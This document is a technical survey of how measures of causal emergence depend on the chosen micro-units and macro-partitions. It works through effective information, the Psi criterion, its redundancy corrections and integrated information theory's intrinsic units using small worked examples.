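# How causal emergence in networks depends on the choice of micro-units and macro-partitions

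## What must be chosen before causal emergence can be measured

A system such as a brain, a circuit or an artificial neural network shows causal emergence when a coarse description of it scores higher than its fine-grained description on some numerical measure of causal strength. The fine-grained description lists the system's smallest parts or states. The system also has many coarser descriptions, in which several parts or states are grouped as one. Causal emergence is surprising at first because the fine-grained description already contains every detail, and so seems to contain all of the causation.

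*Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi, 2013) gave the idea its present mathematical form. The three researchers came to it through integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness in which the grain at which a brain's causal interactions are strongest matters. Hoel made the paper the first chapter of his dissertation, *Brain Organization and Information Integration* (2016). He then connected the idea to communication theory in *When the map is better than the territory* (2016, published in a journal in 2017), which explains the gain at the coarser level by analogy with error-correcting codes.

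Measuring causal emergence requires first choosing the micro-units, a macro-partition or other coarse-graining map, and a measure of causal strength. The *micro-units* are the smallest parts or states in the chosen description. A *macro-partition* divides the micro-units or their states into groups and treats each group as one unit at the higher level. It is the simplest kind of *coarse-graining map*, which is any rule that turns a micro-description into a macro-description.

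### Effective information

Most of the theory concerns systems that have a finite number of states and change state in discrete steps. A *transition matrix* describes such a system completely. Each entry gives the probability of moving from the present state in its row to the next state in its column. The example here is a chain of four states, a, b, c and d. Hoel used it, and it is the first illustration in the survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The system moves from a, b or c to each of those three states with probability 1/3, and if it starts in d, it stays there.

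| Present state | Next: a | Next: b | Next: c | Next: d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| b | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| c | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The original measure of causal strength is *effective information* (EI). The analyst imagines setting the system to each of its n states with equal probability, 1/n. EI is the mutual information, in bits, between the state that was set and the next state, or how much knowing the next state reduces uncertainty about which state was set. The probabilities with which the analyst sets the states form the *intervention distribution*. Because the analyst fixes these probabilities, EI depends only on the transition matrix, not on how often the system visits each state. Yuan and colleagues see this as EI's advantage over mutual information computed from observed behaviour.

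Klein and Hoel (2019), in *Uncertainty and causal emergence in complex networks*, write the measure in the form that is easiest to compute:

EI = (entropy of the average row) − (average entropy of the rows)

The entropy of a row is the sum of −p log₂ p over its entries. It is zero when the next state is certain and log₂ n when all n next states are equally likely. The second term therefore measures the noise in the system. The first term is larger the more evenly the states' effects, taken together, spread over the possible next states.

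In the four-state chain, rows a, b and c each have an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, and row d has none, so the average entropy is 1.19 bits. The average row is (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4), whose entropy is 2 bits. EI is the difference, 0.81 bits.

Two further quantities split EI into its sources. *Determinism* expresses how surely a state fixes its successor, and *degeneracy* how far different states lead to the same successor. On a scale from 0 to 1:

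determinism = 1 − (average entropy of the rows) / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − (entropy of the average row) / log₂ n

Their difference is the *causal primitives score* (CP), which equals EI divided by log₂ n. The four-state chain has a determinism of 0.41 and a degeneracy of 0, so its CP is 0.41. CP reaches its maximum of 1 when every state has its own unique successor. It is 0 when every state leads to every state with equal probability, because determinism is then 0. It is also 0 when every state leads with certainty to the same state, because determinism and degeneracy are then both 1.

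The names vary between papers, which can mislead readers. The early papers call CP "effectiveness". Hoel (2026) renamed it in *Quantifying emergent complexity* when he revised the theory. Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, write it as determinism plus "specificity" minus 1, where specificity is 1 minus degeneracy. Klein and Hoel instead leave determinism and degeneracy in bits, so determinism minus degeneracy equals EI.

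### Building the macro-description

Suppose the analyst now groups a, b and c into one macro-state and leaves d alone. To get the macro transition matrix, the analyst first sums the columns within each group. This counts a move to a, b or c as a move to the same macro-state, so rows a, b and c each become (1, 0) and row d becomes (0, 1). The analyst then averages the rows within each group, which gives (1, 0) for the first group because its rows are now identical. The resulting matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each macro-state leads with certainty to itself.

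The averaging in the second step has a causal interpretation. Hoel explains that setting the system to the macro-state abc means setting it to a, b or c with equal probability and averaging over the results.

EI for the macro-description is easy to find. The average row is (1/2, 1/2), with an entropy of 1 bit, and the rows contain no noise, so EI is 1 bit. This exceeds the micro value of 0.81 by 0.19 bits, and by the definition of Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi that difference is the amount of causal emergence. CP rises from 0.41 to 1. (This is only one of fifteen partitions of four states, and not all of the others do as well.)

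The partition in the example is *lumpable*, meaning that all states within a group have the same probabilities of moving to each group, so averaging gives the exact macro-dynamics. The states in a group need not have identical rows in the original matrix. Hoel gives an eight-state chain in which seven states all have different transition probabilities but never leave the set of seven, and grouping them still yields 1 bit, more than the micro-description has. When a partition is not lumpable, the averaged row describes the group with its states weighted equally, but may not describe any individual state in it.

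### Why a coarser description can score higher

EI is the product of CP and log₂ n. Grouping always reduces n, so the macro-description has higher EI only if CP rises enough to compensate. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi therefore split the change in EI into a part due to size and a part due to CP. In the four-state chain, the smaller size lowers EI by 0.41 bits and the higher CP raises it by 0.59, for a net gain of 0.19.

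The rise can come from either component. In the four-state chain it comes from determinism, since the grouping hides the random shuffling among a, b and c. It can also come from lower degeneracy, so even a system with no noise may show causal emergence. One of the 2013 examples is a network of six AND gates, logic elements that switch on only if both of their inputs are on. The network is fully deterministic, but so many of its states share a successor that its EI is only 2.43 bits out of a possible 6. Grouping the gates into three macro-elements that copy their input raises the EI to 3 bits. If every micro-state has a unique successor, the micro-description has the highest EI its size allows, and no grouping can have a higher EI.

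Shannon's theory of communication gives a deeper explanation. A transition matrix has the same form as a noisy communication channel, with present states as inputs and next states as outputs, and the amount of information that gets through a channel depends on how often the sender uses each input. The highest achievable rate is the channel's capacity. Hoel gives the example of a message of twelve binary digits. A sender who treats a, b, c and d as four separate signals needs six transitions to send it, but many errors occur because the receiver can't tell a, b and c apart. If the sender groups a, b and c into one signal and uses d as the other, the message takes twelve transitions and arrives without error.

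The intervention distribution differs between the two cases. At the micro level, each of the four states has probability 1/4. At the macro level, abc and d each have probability 1/2, so a, b and c get 1/6 apiece and d gets 1/2. If the original four-by-four matrix receives these unequal inputs, the average row has an entropy of 1.79 bits, the noise falls to 0.79 bits, and the mutual information is exactly 1 bit. The micro and macro descriptions therefore carry the same amount of information when both receive the same inputs, and the whole gain comes from the reweighting caused by the grouping. EI by definition imposes equal probabilities separately at each level, though whether it should is disputed.

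Some systems therefore cannot show causal emergence on this measure under any grouping. If all the rows of the matrix are rearrangements of one another and all the columns have equal sums, equal input probabilities already achieve the channel's capacity, so no reweighting can improve on them. Hoel concludes that causal emergence requires some asymmetry in the causal relationships.

### States, elements and other maps

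*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) treats the choice of map, along with the measure, as part of the theory of causal emergence, which formalizes what the early papers did by example. The most consequential distinction among maps, and the easiest to overlook, is between grouping *states* and grouping *elements*.

Two elements that are each either on or off have four joint states, 00, 01, 10 and 11. Grouping states means dividing these four into sets in any way. Grouping elements means merging the two into one larger element and deciding which joint states count as which of its states. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi restrict the grouping of elements by requiring that the macro-state not depend on which element is in which state. They therefore allow {00, 01, 10} against {11}, which could be the merged element's "off" and "on". They forbid {00, 01} against {10, 11}, because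 telling 01 from 10 requires knowing which element is which. Of the fifteen partitions of the four states, only the five that keep 01 and 10 together satisfy the rule when the elements are merged.

Suppose the four states of the chain in the worked example are the joint states of two elements. If d is the state 11, the rule allows the grouping of abc against d, and the system shows causal emergence. If d is the state 01, the same grouping separates 01 from 10, so the rule forbids it, even though the transition matrix is the same.

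Even after one has decided which elements to merge, the result depends on the rule that maps their joint states to macro-states. The main example of the 2013 paper has four noisy AND gates, A, B, C and D, where A and B drive C and D, and C and D drive A and B. Its sixteen micro-states give an EI of 1.15 bits. Merging A with B and C with D, and calling a pair "on" only if both members are on, raises EI to 1.55 bits, which counts as causal emergence. Yuan and colleagues apply a different rule for calling the same pairs "on" or "off", and EI drops to 0.18 bits, far below the micro-level value.

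The two operations are harder to keep apart in work on networks, because a node looks like an element but may be a state in the calculation. Klein and Hoel scale each node's outgoing connections to sum to 1 and read them as the probabilities of a random walker's next move from that node. A network of N nodes then has N states, and its EI cannot exceed log₂ N. A ring of eight nodes, each pointing to the next, reaches this maximum of 3 bits. If the eight nodes are instead binary elements that each copy their neighbour, the same wiring diagram describes a system with 256 joint states, each with a unique successor, and an EI of 8 bits. A claim about "grouping neurons" could refer to either calculation, and readers have to check the transition matrix to find out which.

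Klein and Hoel also vary how a macro-node averages its members' outgoing weights. The simplest kind takes a plain average. Others weight each member by the input it receives from a particular node, or by how often a random walker visits it in the long run, and one kind has an internal delay of one step. These variations are meant to keep the walker's behaviour on the coarse network close to its behaviour on the original. Two analysts may therefore use the same micro-units and partition and still obtain different macro matrices.

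A map need not be a partition, because the analyst can leave states out. Hoel describes an eight-state chain in which six states lead anywhere at random and two lead only to themselves. With all eight states included, EI is 0.63 bits, whereas a model that contains only the two stable states has 1 bit. The analyst can also leave out elements, either by fixing them in one state as a background condition or by letting them vary unobserved, which Hoel calls black-boxing. He does not try to say which of these choices are allowable. His general principle is that the more freedom the analyst has, the closer the best EI comes to the channel's capacity. This freedom is useful for finding the most informative model, but less clearly so for deciding whether a given system is emergent, since a more permissive analyst will find emergence more often.

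For systems with continuous values the natural map is a projection. *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* (2024) deals with systems whose next state is a matrix A times the present state plus random noise with covariance matrix Σ. A matrix W with k rows projects the n-dimensional micro-state onto k directions. The measure is EI per dimension, and the gain from micro to macro is

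ln( |det(WAW†)|^(1/k) / |det A|^(1/n) ) + ln( |det Σ|^(1/2n) / |det(WΣWᵀ)|^(1/2k) )

where W† is the pseudo-inverse of W, the nearest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has. The first term concerns degeneracy and the second determinism. A two-dimensional case is enough to see how much depends on W. Suppose one direction keeps 0.9 of its value at each step, the other keeps 0.1, and the noise is equal in both. Projecting onto the first direction gives a gain of half the logarithm of 9, about 1.10 in natural units. Projecting onto the second gives −1.10. The choice of direction reverses the sign and leaves the magnitude alone.

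### Units and their resolution

The micro-description is itself a choice, though many papers on the theory take it as given. Jansma and Hoel, for example, explicitly assume that the microscale is well defined and that all its transition probabilities are known. This is harmless for a Markov chain on paper, but it is a large assumption for a neural network. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes work by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues on language models in which the units are attention heads (components that carry information between positions in a text) or expert modules (sub-networks of which the model uses only some at a time). The researchers recorded each unit as a single number per token, the length of its output vector. They could equally have chosen single neurons or whole layers as units, and recording only the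 length discards the vector's direction.

The size of the effect can depend entirely on how finely the analyst divides the states. Hoel generalises the four-state chain to one with n states, of which n − 1 shuffle at random among themselves and the last stays put. The micro EI is 0.81 bits with four states, a little over half a bit with eight, and approaches zero as n grows. The macro-description, which records only whether the system is in the shuffling set or in the last state, has an EI of 1 bit for every n. Hoel uses this example to show how large causal emergence can become, but the example also shows that an analyst who divides the same noisy region into smaller pieces will report more emergence, although nothing at the macro level has changed.

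Measured causal emergence also depends on the time step chosen for the micro level. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi construct a pair of elements that respond to a burst of two successive spikes with another burst of two. The EI of this system is 0.16 bits over single time steps, because one step cannot capture a rule that spans two. It is 1.38 bits over pairs of steps, and 2 bits when each pair becomes one macro-step with the states "on" and "off". Hoel et al. report a causal emergence of 0.62 bits, measured from the two-step figure. Measured from the one-step figure, it would have been 1.84 bits.

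Yuan and colleagues review a method for neural networks with continuous values. It divides the range of each input and output into small intervals and treats each combination of intervals as a state. Ten units with ten intervals each have ten billion states, so the method becomes impractical for large networks. Another method avoids intervals by treating the network as a smooth function with Gaussian noise added to its output, but the analyst must then specify the amount of noise.

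### The choice of measure

EI and CP can disagree about whether emergence has occurred. In another chain of four states, each of the first two moves to either of those two with probability 1/2, and the last two each stay where they are. Its EI is 1.5 bits and its CP is 0.75. Grouping the first two states together and the last two together gives a deterministic two-state chain with an EI of 1 bit and a CP of 1. The grouping therefore lowers EI by half a bit but raises CP by a quarter of its full scale. This happens because EI depends on the number of states a description distinguishes, while CP normalizes for that number, so CP favours macro-descriptions with few states more than EI does.

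Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, compared measures of causation from several fields. The later version, *Consilience in Causation*, includes over a dozen. Every measure showed causal emergence under some conditions, and EI was the most conservative. The only case without it was system-wide EI calculated with the observed distribution of states instead of equal probabilities. Causal emergence is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to EI. The measures are still not interchangeable, because they may give different results for a particular system and grouping.

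### A second family: the practical criterion

EI and its relatives compare one whole description with another. A different family of measures compares a whole with its parts taken singly. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, begin with a system of n parts, X¹ to Xⁿ, and a feature V that one can compute from the parts' present condition, such as the centre of a flock of birds. They ask whether V predicts the system's future in a way that no single part does. The full answer requires a decomposition of information that is very hard to compute in large systems, so they offer a *practical criterion*, Psi:

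Psi(V) = I(Vₜ ; Vₜ′) − Σⱼ I(Xʲₜ ; Vₜ′)

Here I stands for mutual information, t for the present and t′ for a later time. The first term is the information the macro-variable provides about its own future. The second term, which is subtracted, is the sum of the information each micro-unit alone provides about that future.

The simplest case of a positive Psi involves parity, which is whether the number of units that are on is even or odd. Suppose a system of binary units changes at random, except that its parity stays the same with probability 0.9. The state of any one unit gives no information about present or future parity, so the sum is zero, and Psi is the 0.53 bits of information that present parity gives about future parity. In a less artificial test, Rosas and colleagues ran the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, on a board of 225 cells. Their V recorded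 which types of moving pattern were present before and after a collision. The mutual information between V and its own future was 0.99 and Psi was 0.58, so the sum over individual cells was roughly 0.41.

Psi can be calculated from recorded data, without a transition matrix or equal-probability interventions, so "causal" here has the weaker sense that one thing helps to predict another. A positive value is sufficient for emergence as Rosas and colleagues define it, but a negative value does not rule it out, because Psi subtracts shared information repeatedly. If ten units all carry the same information about the future of V, Psi subtracts it ten times. Riedl and Rosas repeat this warning in 2026, and add that researchers can now train a model to find a V with a high Psi, whereas earlier they had to propose one.

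Psi still depends on choices, although no macro-partition appears in its formula. Someone must supply V or a method for finding it, and the dependence on micro-units is if anything greater than for EI. EI for the four-state chain requires only a list of states, while Psi for the same chain is undefined until someone specifies the parts. Suppose the chain starts in each state with equal probability, and V records whether it is in d. V then carries 0.81 bits of information about its own future. If the four states are the joint states of two binary elements, each element alone carries 0.31 bits about that future, and Psi is 0.19. (That this matches the gain in EI is a coincidence.) If instead one of the units directly records whether the system is in d, that unit alone carries the full 0.81 bits, and Psi cannot rise above zero. Rosas and colleagues accept this dependence, and say that emergence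 in their theory is always "with respect to a given microscopic partition."

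## Exact calculations that vary the micro-units

When a system is small enough to write out in full, an analyst can keep its behaviour fixed, change only how it is divided into units, and recalculate the score by hand. The calculation uses no data or estimates, so any change in the score comes from the change in units. Such calculations can show whether a measure depends on the choice of units and why, but not how often this happens in real systems.

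### A finer count of noisy states

The simplest case is Hoel's n-state chain, with its n − 1 shuffling states and one that stays put. If the analyst sets each state with probability 1/n, every next state is equally likely too, so the average row has an entropy of log₂ n. Each of the n − 1 shuffling rows has an entropy of log₂(n − 1), and the last row has none. Therefore

EI = log₂ n − ((n − 1)/n) log₂(n − 1) = h(1/n)

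where h(p) is the *binary entropy*, the uncertainty in bits about a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability p. The next state reveals whether the analyst had set the system to the last state, and nothing else. At the micro level the answer is yes once in n times, so learning it removes h(1/n) bits of uncertainty. The two-group description sets the last state half the time, and the same answer is then worth a full bit.

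| Number of states | Micro EI (bits) | Gain in EI from grouping | Micro CP | Gain in CP from grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The gain in EI approaches 1 bit as the number of noisy states grows, and Hoel gives log₂ m as the general upper limit for a description with m macro-states.

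The gain in EI requires an uneven division, not just a finer one, because only an uneven division makes equal probabilities for the micro-states unequal for the groups. Suppose the analyst also divides the last state into sub-states that shuffle among themselves. With k states in one set and m in the other, the micro EI is h(m/(k + m)). If eight states are divided seven and one, grouping them gives the gain of 0.46 bits in the table. If they are divided four and four, the micro EI is exactly 1 bit and grouping gains nothing. Grouping raises CP for any division into noisy sub-states, including the four-and-four chain, where CP rises from 0.33 to 1.

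If the states are physically distinct, the two eight-state chains are different systems, and it isn't odd that their scores differ. The difference is a problem when an analyst has created the states by dividing up something continuous.

### Cutting a continuous range into bins

Suppose a unit's output always equals its input, which can take any value between 0 and 1. To calculate EI from a transition matrix, the analyst divides this range into b equal bins. Each bin leads with certainty to itself, so EI is log₂ b: 1 bit for two bins, 3.32 for ten and 8 for 256. Hoel similarly compares a light switch, with an EI of 1 bit, to a light dial with 256 distinguishable settings and an EI of 8 bits, and argues that the dial's higher EI correctly reflects its greater causal influence. This is reasonable for a dial that really has 256 settings, but a continuous unit has no fixed number of settings,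 and its EI grows without limit as the bins shrink. CP is 1 at every resolution, so there is no emergence by either measure here, but the EI value depends entirely on the analyst's choice of bins.

Noise limits this. Suppose the unit's value lies on a ring of circumference 1 and moves forward at each step by a random amount, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1/8. With eight bins, a value that starts at a random point in a bin is equally likely to stay there or move to the next one. Each row of the transition matrix then has an entropy of 1 bit, so EI is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. The same reasoning gives the other rows of the table.

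| Bins | EI (bits) | CP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 0.63 |
| 32 | 2.75 | 0.55 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 0.48 |

EI now levels off towards 3 bits. It falls with every merger, so it never indicates emergence in this example. Of these six divisions, CP is highest for the one whose bins are as wide as the noise. An analyst who starts from 64 bins and merges them into eight will find that CP rises by 0.19 and will report causal emergence. One who starts from eight bins will find that merging lowers CP and will report none. Both find that eight bins give the best description by CP, so the starting resolution determines whether they report emergence and how much, while the favoured scale reflects something real about the unit.

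### Relabelling the same joint states

The choice of units can also matter when the number of states stays the same. Suppose two binary units change at random but keep their parity, so 00 and 11 each lead to 00 or 11 with equal probability, and 01 and 10 each lead to 01 or 10 with equal probability. All four starting states are equally likely, and the macro-variable V is the parity. The current parity provides 1 bit of information about the future parity, and neither unit alone provides any, so the practical criterion Psi is 1.

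Two other binary quantities, the parity and the value of the second unit, also describe the same four states. Each pair of values still identifies one state, so the new labels carry the same information as the old ones. But parity is now a micro-unit, and by itself it provides the full bit of information about V's future, while the second unit provides none. Psi is therefore 1 − 1 − 0 = 0.

EI is 1 bit under both labellings, and no relabelling of joint states can ever change it. Renaming states puts the rows and columns of the transition matrix in a new order, and entropy does not depend on the order of the probabilities. To calculate Psi, by contrast, the analyst needs to know what each unit tells by itself, and gets this by pooling all the joint states in which the unit has a given value. New labels pool different states. Any measure that adds up the contributions of parts can change in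 this way. (EI is safe only while the analyst groups states and not elements.)

As Varley and Hoel (2022) argue in *Emergence as the conversion of information*, a difference between joint and isolated behaviour does not by itself show what a reduction to a lower scale would lose. For example, grouping the parity pair's states by parity leaves EI at 1 bit, so by that measure there is no causal emergence, whatever the value of Psi.

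In a note to their 2020 paper, Rosas and colleagues thought it plausible that a system could have the capacity for emergence in one microscopic representation and lack it in another. The parity pair proves this, since its units jointly carry 1 bit about the system's future that neither carries alone in the original labelling, but no such information in the new one.

In *Greater than the parts*, Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021) respond to the objection by denying that this dependence is a defect. They argue that because their theory concerns the relation between a whole and its parts, its result should be able to change when the parts do. They add that probabilities describe a state of knowledge, which includes the coordinates used to describe a system. The reply is convincing for a flock, where the parts are clearly birds. It is less helpful when it is unclear what the parts are, as with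 directions in the activation space of a neural network (the space of all combinations of values that its units can take).

A positive Psi does not by itself show that the units interact. Two unconnected bits that never change also keep their parity. If all four starting states are equally likely, Psi for parity is again 1, and relabelling again brings it to 0.

### Copies, and the correction for redundancy

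Redundancy instead lowers Psi. Suppose a bit V keeps its value from step to step and each of N units carries a copy of it. V provides 1 bit of information about its own future, and so does each unit, so Psi is 1 − N. For ten copies, Psi is −9 if each copy is a separate unit, −4 if they are grouped into five pairs, and 0 if they are treated as a single unit. Psi is correctly never positive, since any one unit already provides all the information about V's future, but its magnitude depends only on the number of units.

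Copies do more harm when the system also has real synergy. Suppose the system contains the N copies and a further pair of bits whose parity is preserved over time, and V records both the copied bit and the parity. V then carries 2 bits of information about its future, and Psi subtracts one bit for each copy, so Psi is 2 − N. The pair holds one bit of joint information however many copies there are, but Psi no longer detects it once there are two or more.

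*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by adding the over-subtracted information back in stages. The first stage estimates the information about V's future that all N units share and adds it back N − 1 times. Later stages correct for information shared by N − 1 units, then N − 2, and so on, taking into account what earlier stages restored, until only synergy remains. Sas and colleagues define shared information as the *minimum mutual information*, the smallest amount that any one of the sharing units carries about V's future. For the copied bit this is 1 bit, so the first stage adds N − 1 bits and the score becomes 0 for any number of copies.

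Sas and colleagues tried the correction on a simulated flock of ten birds, with the flock's centre of mass as V and twenty runs for each setting. When the birds did not avoid one another and circled in a rigid formation, the average Psi was −1.39, and the first stage raised it to 0.66. A looser flock went from 0.63 to 0.78. With strong avoidance, the flock nearly dissolved and its score of about 0.34 barely changed. After full correction, the rigid flock scored higher than the looser one, reversing their original order. In recordings of six schools of ten ayu, a Japanese sweetfish, the first stage raised the average from −0.01 to 0.98. The researchers had expected a positive score because the schools visibly move together, so this result matches their intuition but does not test the measure against a known answer.

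The correction can also add back too much redundancy. Under the minimum rule, fully corrected Psi equals V's information about its own future minus the information from the single most informative unit. If two independent bits each persist and V records both, V provides 2 bits of information and each unit provides 1. Ordinary Psi is then 0, which is correct because the whole is exactly the sum of its parts. Corrected Psi is 2 − 1 = 1, because the rule treats two different bits as one shared bit when they are equal in amount. Two independent Gaussian quantities produce the same error. Riedl and Rosas describe the minimum rule as standard for Gaussian variables and elsewhere as an upper bound on redundancy, and adding back an upper bound can overcorrect. This may account for some of the rise in the flock and fish scores. The corrected measure is the better choice for large, redundant systems,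 but its result depends on the definition of redundancy as well as on the units.

### Changing the basis of a linear layer

For continuous systems, relabelling becomes a change of basis, and EI loses its general immunity. Consider a layer that computes y = Wx + e, where x lists the inputs, W is a matrix of weights and e is Gaussian noise with covariance Σ. No distribution gives equal probability to every value on an unlimited range, so the analyst must choose how to set the inputs. If each input gets an independent Gaussian value with variance σ², the mutual information between inputs and outputs is

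EI = ½ log₂ det(I + σ² W Wᵀ Σ⁻¹)

where I is the identity matrix. Now let the analyst use new input coordinates Rx and set *those* with equal variance. WWᵀ becomes W(RᵀR)⁻¹Wᵀ, which is the same as before whenever R is a rotation. A rescaling changes it. On the output side any invertible change of coordinates is harmless, provided that the analyst transforms the noise along with the signal. Resetting the noise to equal strength in the new coordinates would be a change to the system.

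In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate keeps 0.968 of its value at each step, plus noise with a variance of 1/16, and the second takes a fresh random value with a variance of 1. If the analyst sets both inputs with a variance of 1, the signal in the first coordinate is fifteen times as strong as the noise, and EI is ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees leaves EI at 2 bits, but changing only the units of measurement can lower it. If the analyst keeps the original axes and records the first coordinate in units half as large, its values double, so an input variance of 1 on the new scale moves the coordinate only half as far as before. EI then drops to ½ log₂(1 + 15/4), or 1.12 bits.

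Rotation doesn't change the distribution of settings here because equal-variance Gaussian settings form a round cloud. If the analyst instead draws each input uniformly between fixed limits, the cloud is a square, and rotating it gives a different set of settings. The first coordinate is then uniform in the original basis, while in a basis rotated by 45 degrees it is a scaled sum of two uniform values, which has the same variance but a triangular distribution. As the noise in the example shrinks, this change in the direction of the axes alone makes the EI for the rotated units exceed the EI for the original ones by a modest amount, which approaches ½ log₂ e − ½, or about 0.22 bits.

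Rotation can change Psi even in the Gaussian case. Let V be the persistent first coordinate of the same system, observed as it runs. V carries 2 bits about its own future. With the original coordinates as units, the first unit provides the same 2 bits, so Psi is 0. After the rotation, each unit is half signal and half fresh noise and provides only 0.46 bits about V's future. Psi rises to 2 − 0.91 = 1.09 bits, while EI stays at 2 bits.

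### Intrinsic units

Integrated information theory is the main proposal for choosing micro-units without relying on the analyst's judgment. According to the theory, a conscious system must be a definite thing with definite parts, and its own causal structure should determine what those parts are. The right units are the ones that maximize *integrated information*, Φ. To calculate Φ, one cuts the system into parts by replacing the severed connections with noise, measures how much of the system's causal power over its own past and future is lost, and takes the loss from the least damaging cut. If some cut causes no loss, Φ is zero. As Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues explain in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2023), candidate units range from brain regions through neurons and molecules down to quarks or anything finer.

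*Can the macro beat the micro?* (Hoel, Albantakis, Marshall and Tononi, 2016) showed that in small simulated networks with noise or degeneracy, Φ can be highest at a coarser level, because the macro-units constrain their causes and effects more selectively. The proposal therefore does not always select the finest units.

The macro-units in those networks averaged over similar elements. Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2018), in *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, studied groups of unlike elements, such as the molecules of a neuron, whose specialised roles an average would blur. A *black box* takes its state from one output element at a set time and hides the rest. One of their systems has three XOR gates, which switch on if exactly one of two inputs is on, joined through six elements that only delay the signal. Its Φ is 0.25 when it is described as nine elements and 1.875 when it is described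 as three black boxes, each updating over two time steps. Both descriptions contain three causal mechanisms of equal strength, but in the black-box description the mechanisms overlap, so every cut damages all of them, whereas a cut at the micro level damages only one.

Φ did not increase steadily as the units became coarser. A larger system of 55 NOR gates, which switch on only when all their inputs are off, had a Φ of 0.453. Grouping the gates into twenty AND and OR gates gave a Φ of 0.080, and grouping them into five majority gates gave 2.333. Each of these values was a local peak, and the other groupings that Marshall and colleagues examined had a Φ of zero.

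The 2018 rule tested only the whole system, with cuts that could pass through the middle of a macro-unit. In *Intrinsic units*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026) reject this as inconsistent, since a system that exists as a set of macro-units should be cut between them. They test each candidate unit directly. It must be *maximally irreducible within*, meaning that its constituents, taken together, have more integrated information than any smaller or finer system built from them. A larger system may have more. The *intrinsic units* are the units of whichever system has the most integrated information among all systems whose units pass this test.

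The test prevents unrelated elements from being grouped into a unit. In one example, two unconnected elements have no integrated information as a pair, so they cannot form a unit. A very weak connection, which raises the chance of switching on by 0.01, gives the pair integrated information of only 0.005, still less than one element has alone. When the connection raises that chance by 0.25, the pair passes the test.

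In three worked systems, macro-units have higher values than micro-units under the new rule. Two elements that approximate noisy AND gates have a value of 0.005 as a pair and 0.788 as a single macro-unit. In a set of four elements, the best micro-level system has a value of 0.044, and a system of two macro-units has 1.004. In a set of eight, black-boxing raises the highest value from 0.135 to 1.118.

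The theory also removes two of the earlier puzzles. It requires every unit to have exactly two states, because extra states could hide any amount of causal power inside a unit. This stipulation rules out the growth of log₂ b with the number of bins. The theory also assumes that, given the present state of the whole, the units' next states are independent of one another. The randomly changing parity pair violates this condition in its original labelling, where Psi was 1, because the two bits must agree after 00. That labelling is therefore inadmissible as a complete micro-description. Relabelled as parity and second bit, the pair satisfies the condition.

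Every deterministic system meets the condition, however, because its next states are certain and so trivially independent. If two bits swap values at every step, each depends entirely on the other. Any cut between them changes how the pair behaves, so Φ is above zero. The same four states can instead be labeled by parity and the second bit. Parity never changes and takes no input from the second bit. Marshall and colleagues observed in 2018 that any system is reducible if it includes an element that receives nothing from the rest, so Φ is zero under this labeling. Both labelings give the same four-state matrix, up to the order of its rows and columns, and an EI of 2 bits.

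Defenders of the theory can answer that micro-units are whatever an experimenter can ultimately observe and manipulate, so physics rather than notation determines the labels. This is a reasonable answer for a circuit with two wires, but it doesn't settle the question for software, where one can set a combination of values as easily as a single value. Someone still has to supply a list of micro-units before the procedure can select a grain above them.

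A related objection is that real matter does not come as such a list. Barrett and Mediano argued in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined* (2019) that Φ has no proper definition for physical systems in general. Barrett repeats the point in *Integrated information theory* (2026) and adds that nobody has computed Φ on any real physical system. Marshall and colleagues concede much of the practical objection, since their examples assume a complete and unchanging transition matrix, and they offer the theory as heuristic guidance at most for real systems.

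The search is also enormous. Two binary elements over one update allow 14 ways of defining a macro-unit's state, and Marshall and colleagues checked them all. Four elements over two updates, the size of each black box in their eight-element system, allow 2²⁵⁶ − 2 definitions, or about 10⁷⁷. For the eight-element system and the four-element one, they tried one promising definition per unit. This shows that a macro-level scores higher than the micro-level, but not that these are the intrinsic units.

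Even a completed search would only identify the units picked out by the theory's rule of choosing the maximum. That rule comes from the theory's account of what it is for a conscious system to exist, so a reader who rejects the account has no independent reason to use the rule as the standard for causal emergence. Marshall and colleagues distinguish intrinsic units from "extrinsic" ones, the local peaks that help an experimenter understand how a system works. A brain may have many extrinsic units, from ion channels to groups of neurons.

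## Comparing every possible partition in small systems

An analyst who reports only one high-scoring partition does not show how the others would score. In a small system, the analyst can score them all. The four-state chain, which moves at random among a, b and c but stays in d if it starts there, is small enough to score by hand. In the table, bars separate the groups.

| Partition | Number of this type | EI (bits) | CP | Lumpable? |
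|---|---|---|---|---|
| a\|b\|c\|d (micro) | 1 | 0.81 | 0.41 | yes |
| ab\|c\|d | 3 | 0.92 | 0.58 | yes |
| abc\|d | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| ad\|b\|c | 3 | 0.07 | 0.05 | no |
| ab\|cd | 3 | 0.08 | 0.08 | no |
| abd\|c | 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| abcd | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |

(With a single state, CP is strictly 0 divided by 0. The table counts it as 0.)

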